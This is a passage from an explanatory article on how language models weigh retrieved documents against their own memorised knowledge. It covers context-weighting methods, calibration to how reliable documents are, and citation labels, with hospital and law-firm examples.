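AdaCAD sets a larger α when the model's predictions with and without the context differ more, but the size of the difference does not show which prediction is right. Among the cases with wrong facts, the average α was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was not.

### Finding out which source is wrong

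The second policy works only if the system can solve this problem. When Qwen3.5-35B was given wrong facts for questions it could answer on its own, it gave the right answer only 8.2% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran raised this to 67.0% by having the model first write notes on what it could recall about the supplied facts.

Another obstacle, according to Augenstein, is that in tests from 2024, altered contexts changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change often. The reverse would be more sensible, since a document is more likely to contain news about who holds an office than about where a city is. Augenstein also reports that a comparison of techniques for steering models towards the context found none that was clearly best.

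A fixed rule can't be best everywhere, as Pham Van and Tran show with a short argument. Score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0. If a share π of the contexts is right, a rule that ignores π has the average score

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1-\pi) S(0)$$

where *S*(1) is its score on right contexts and *S*(0) its score on wrong ones. Suppose that one rule follows the context and scores 0.70 and −0.65, while another relies mainly on memory and scores 0.40 and −0.10. If 90% of contexts are right, the first rule wins by 0.565 to 0.35. If half are right, the second wins by 0.15 to 0.025. They are equal when about 65% are right.

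Pham Van and Tran therefore have the user state how often the context is right, and their system adjusts its confidence to match. They trained it on data where a quarter of the contexts were right. Suppose it gives the document's answer a 40% chance of being correct, which is odds of 2 to 3. If three quarters of a hospital's documents are right, the odds that a document is right are 3 to 1, nine times the 1 to 3 in the training data. Multiplying the answer's odds by nine gives 6 to 1, or about 86%. The system gives an answer only if that answer's probability is above 50%, so it would now give the document's answer, which it would not have given before.

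On their own questions, this system scored 45.3 out of 100 with the Qwen model, against 29.4 for the best alternative. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, the Qwen model scored 2.0 with the system and 11.4 with an ordinary prompt. Pham Van and Tran explain that the model's own answers were wrong on 60% of these questions, so its memory was of little use.

Canedo's results support the same conclusion. When the models received facts about an unrelated question and could use their own knowledge, they scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on the rest. A model has almost certainly never learned one woman's allergies or the terms of an unpublished contract. If the record of them is wrong, the model can at most use its stored knowledge to flag an entry as implausible. The second policy therefore makes sense only for general knowledge, and even there a system needs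 evidence about which source is more reliable.

### What a label can record

The third policy avoids choosing between the documents and the model's memory, but it requires labels. A label could record where a statement came from or whether the documents support it. Current methods are not reliable enough to label where a statement came from. Fewer than half the claims flagged by the best detector of memory-based statements came from memory, and researchers have trained probes on short answers from small models. A model's own report of what it "knows" is no substitute, because the document may have influenced that report too, as it did one of DisentQA's parametric answers.

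Labels of support are more practical because readers can check them. Asking for line numbers can also improve the answers. In Banerjee and colleagues' long-text tests, it raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points at lengths of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, but it did not help GPT-OSS-120B.

One of their questions shows how a correct line number can still mislead. A book contains the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to answer "Stuart" and cite that line, but the answer also depends on the fact that brandade contains fish, which the line does not state. The warning about warfarin and ibuprofen also relies on outside knowledge, and a citation to the patient's record would leave out the medical premise that a doctor needs to check.

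When Banerjee and colleagues also put the second fact in the text, some models rarely cited it. GPT-5 cited the first fact in 95.1% of cases and the second in 98.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the first in 64.6% and the second in 21.4%. Most models gave fewer answers that were both correct and fully cited when the second fact conflicted with common knowledge.

A useful label would therefore show which parts of an inference come from the documents. The hospital's summary could list the two prescriptions with their dates and line numbers, then state that taking the drugs together raises the risk of bleeding and mark that statement "not in the record". Software could look for a guideline that supports the marked statement. The doctor would know to check the prescriptions against the record and the bleeding risk against medical sources.

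This suggests a different policy for each kind of statement. Facts about the patient should come only from the record, because the model has no other way to know them and an invented fact could do serious harm. General medical knowledge can come from the model if the summary labels it, since a strict ban would also remove the warning. A system would need to tell the two kinds of statement apart, which is easier than tracing a statement's source because it depends only on what the statement is about.

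A law firm could divide its work in a similar way. Quotations would have to come from the retrieved cases, so that software can check them word for word. The model could still suggest from memory that a later decision may have overruled one of those cases, as long as the draft marks this as a lead for the lawyer to check.
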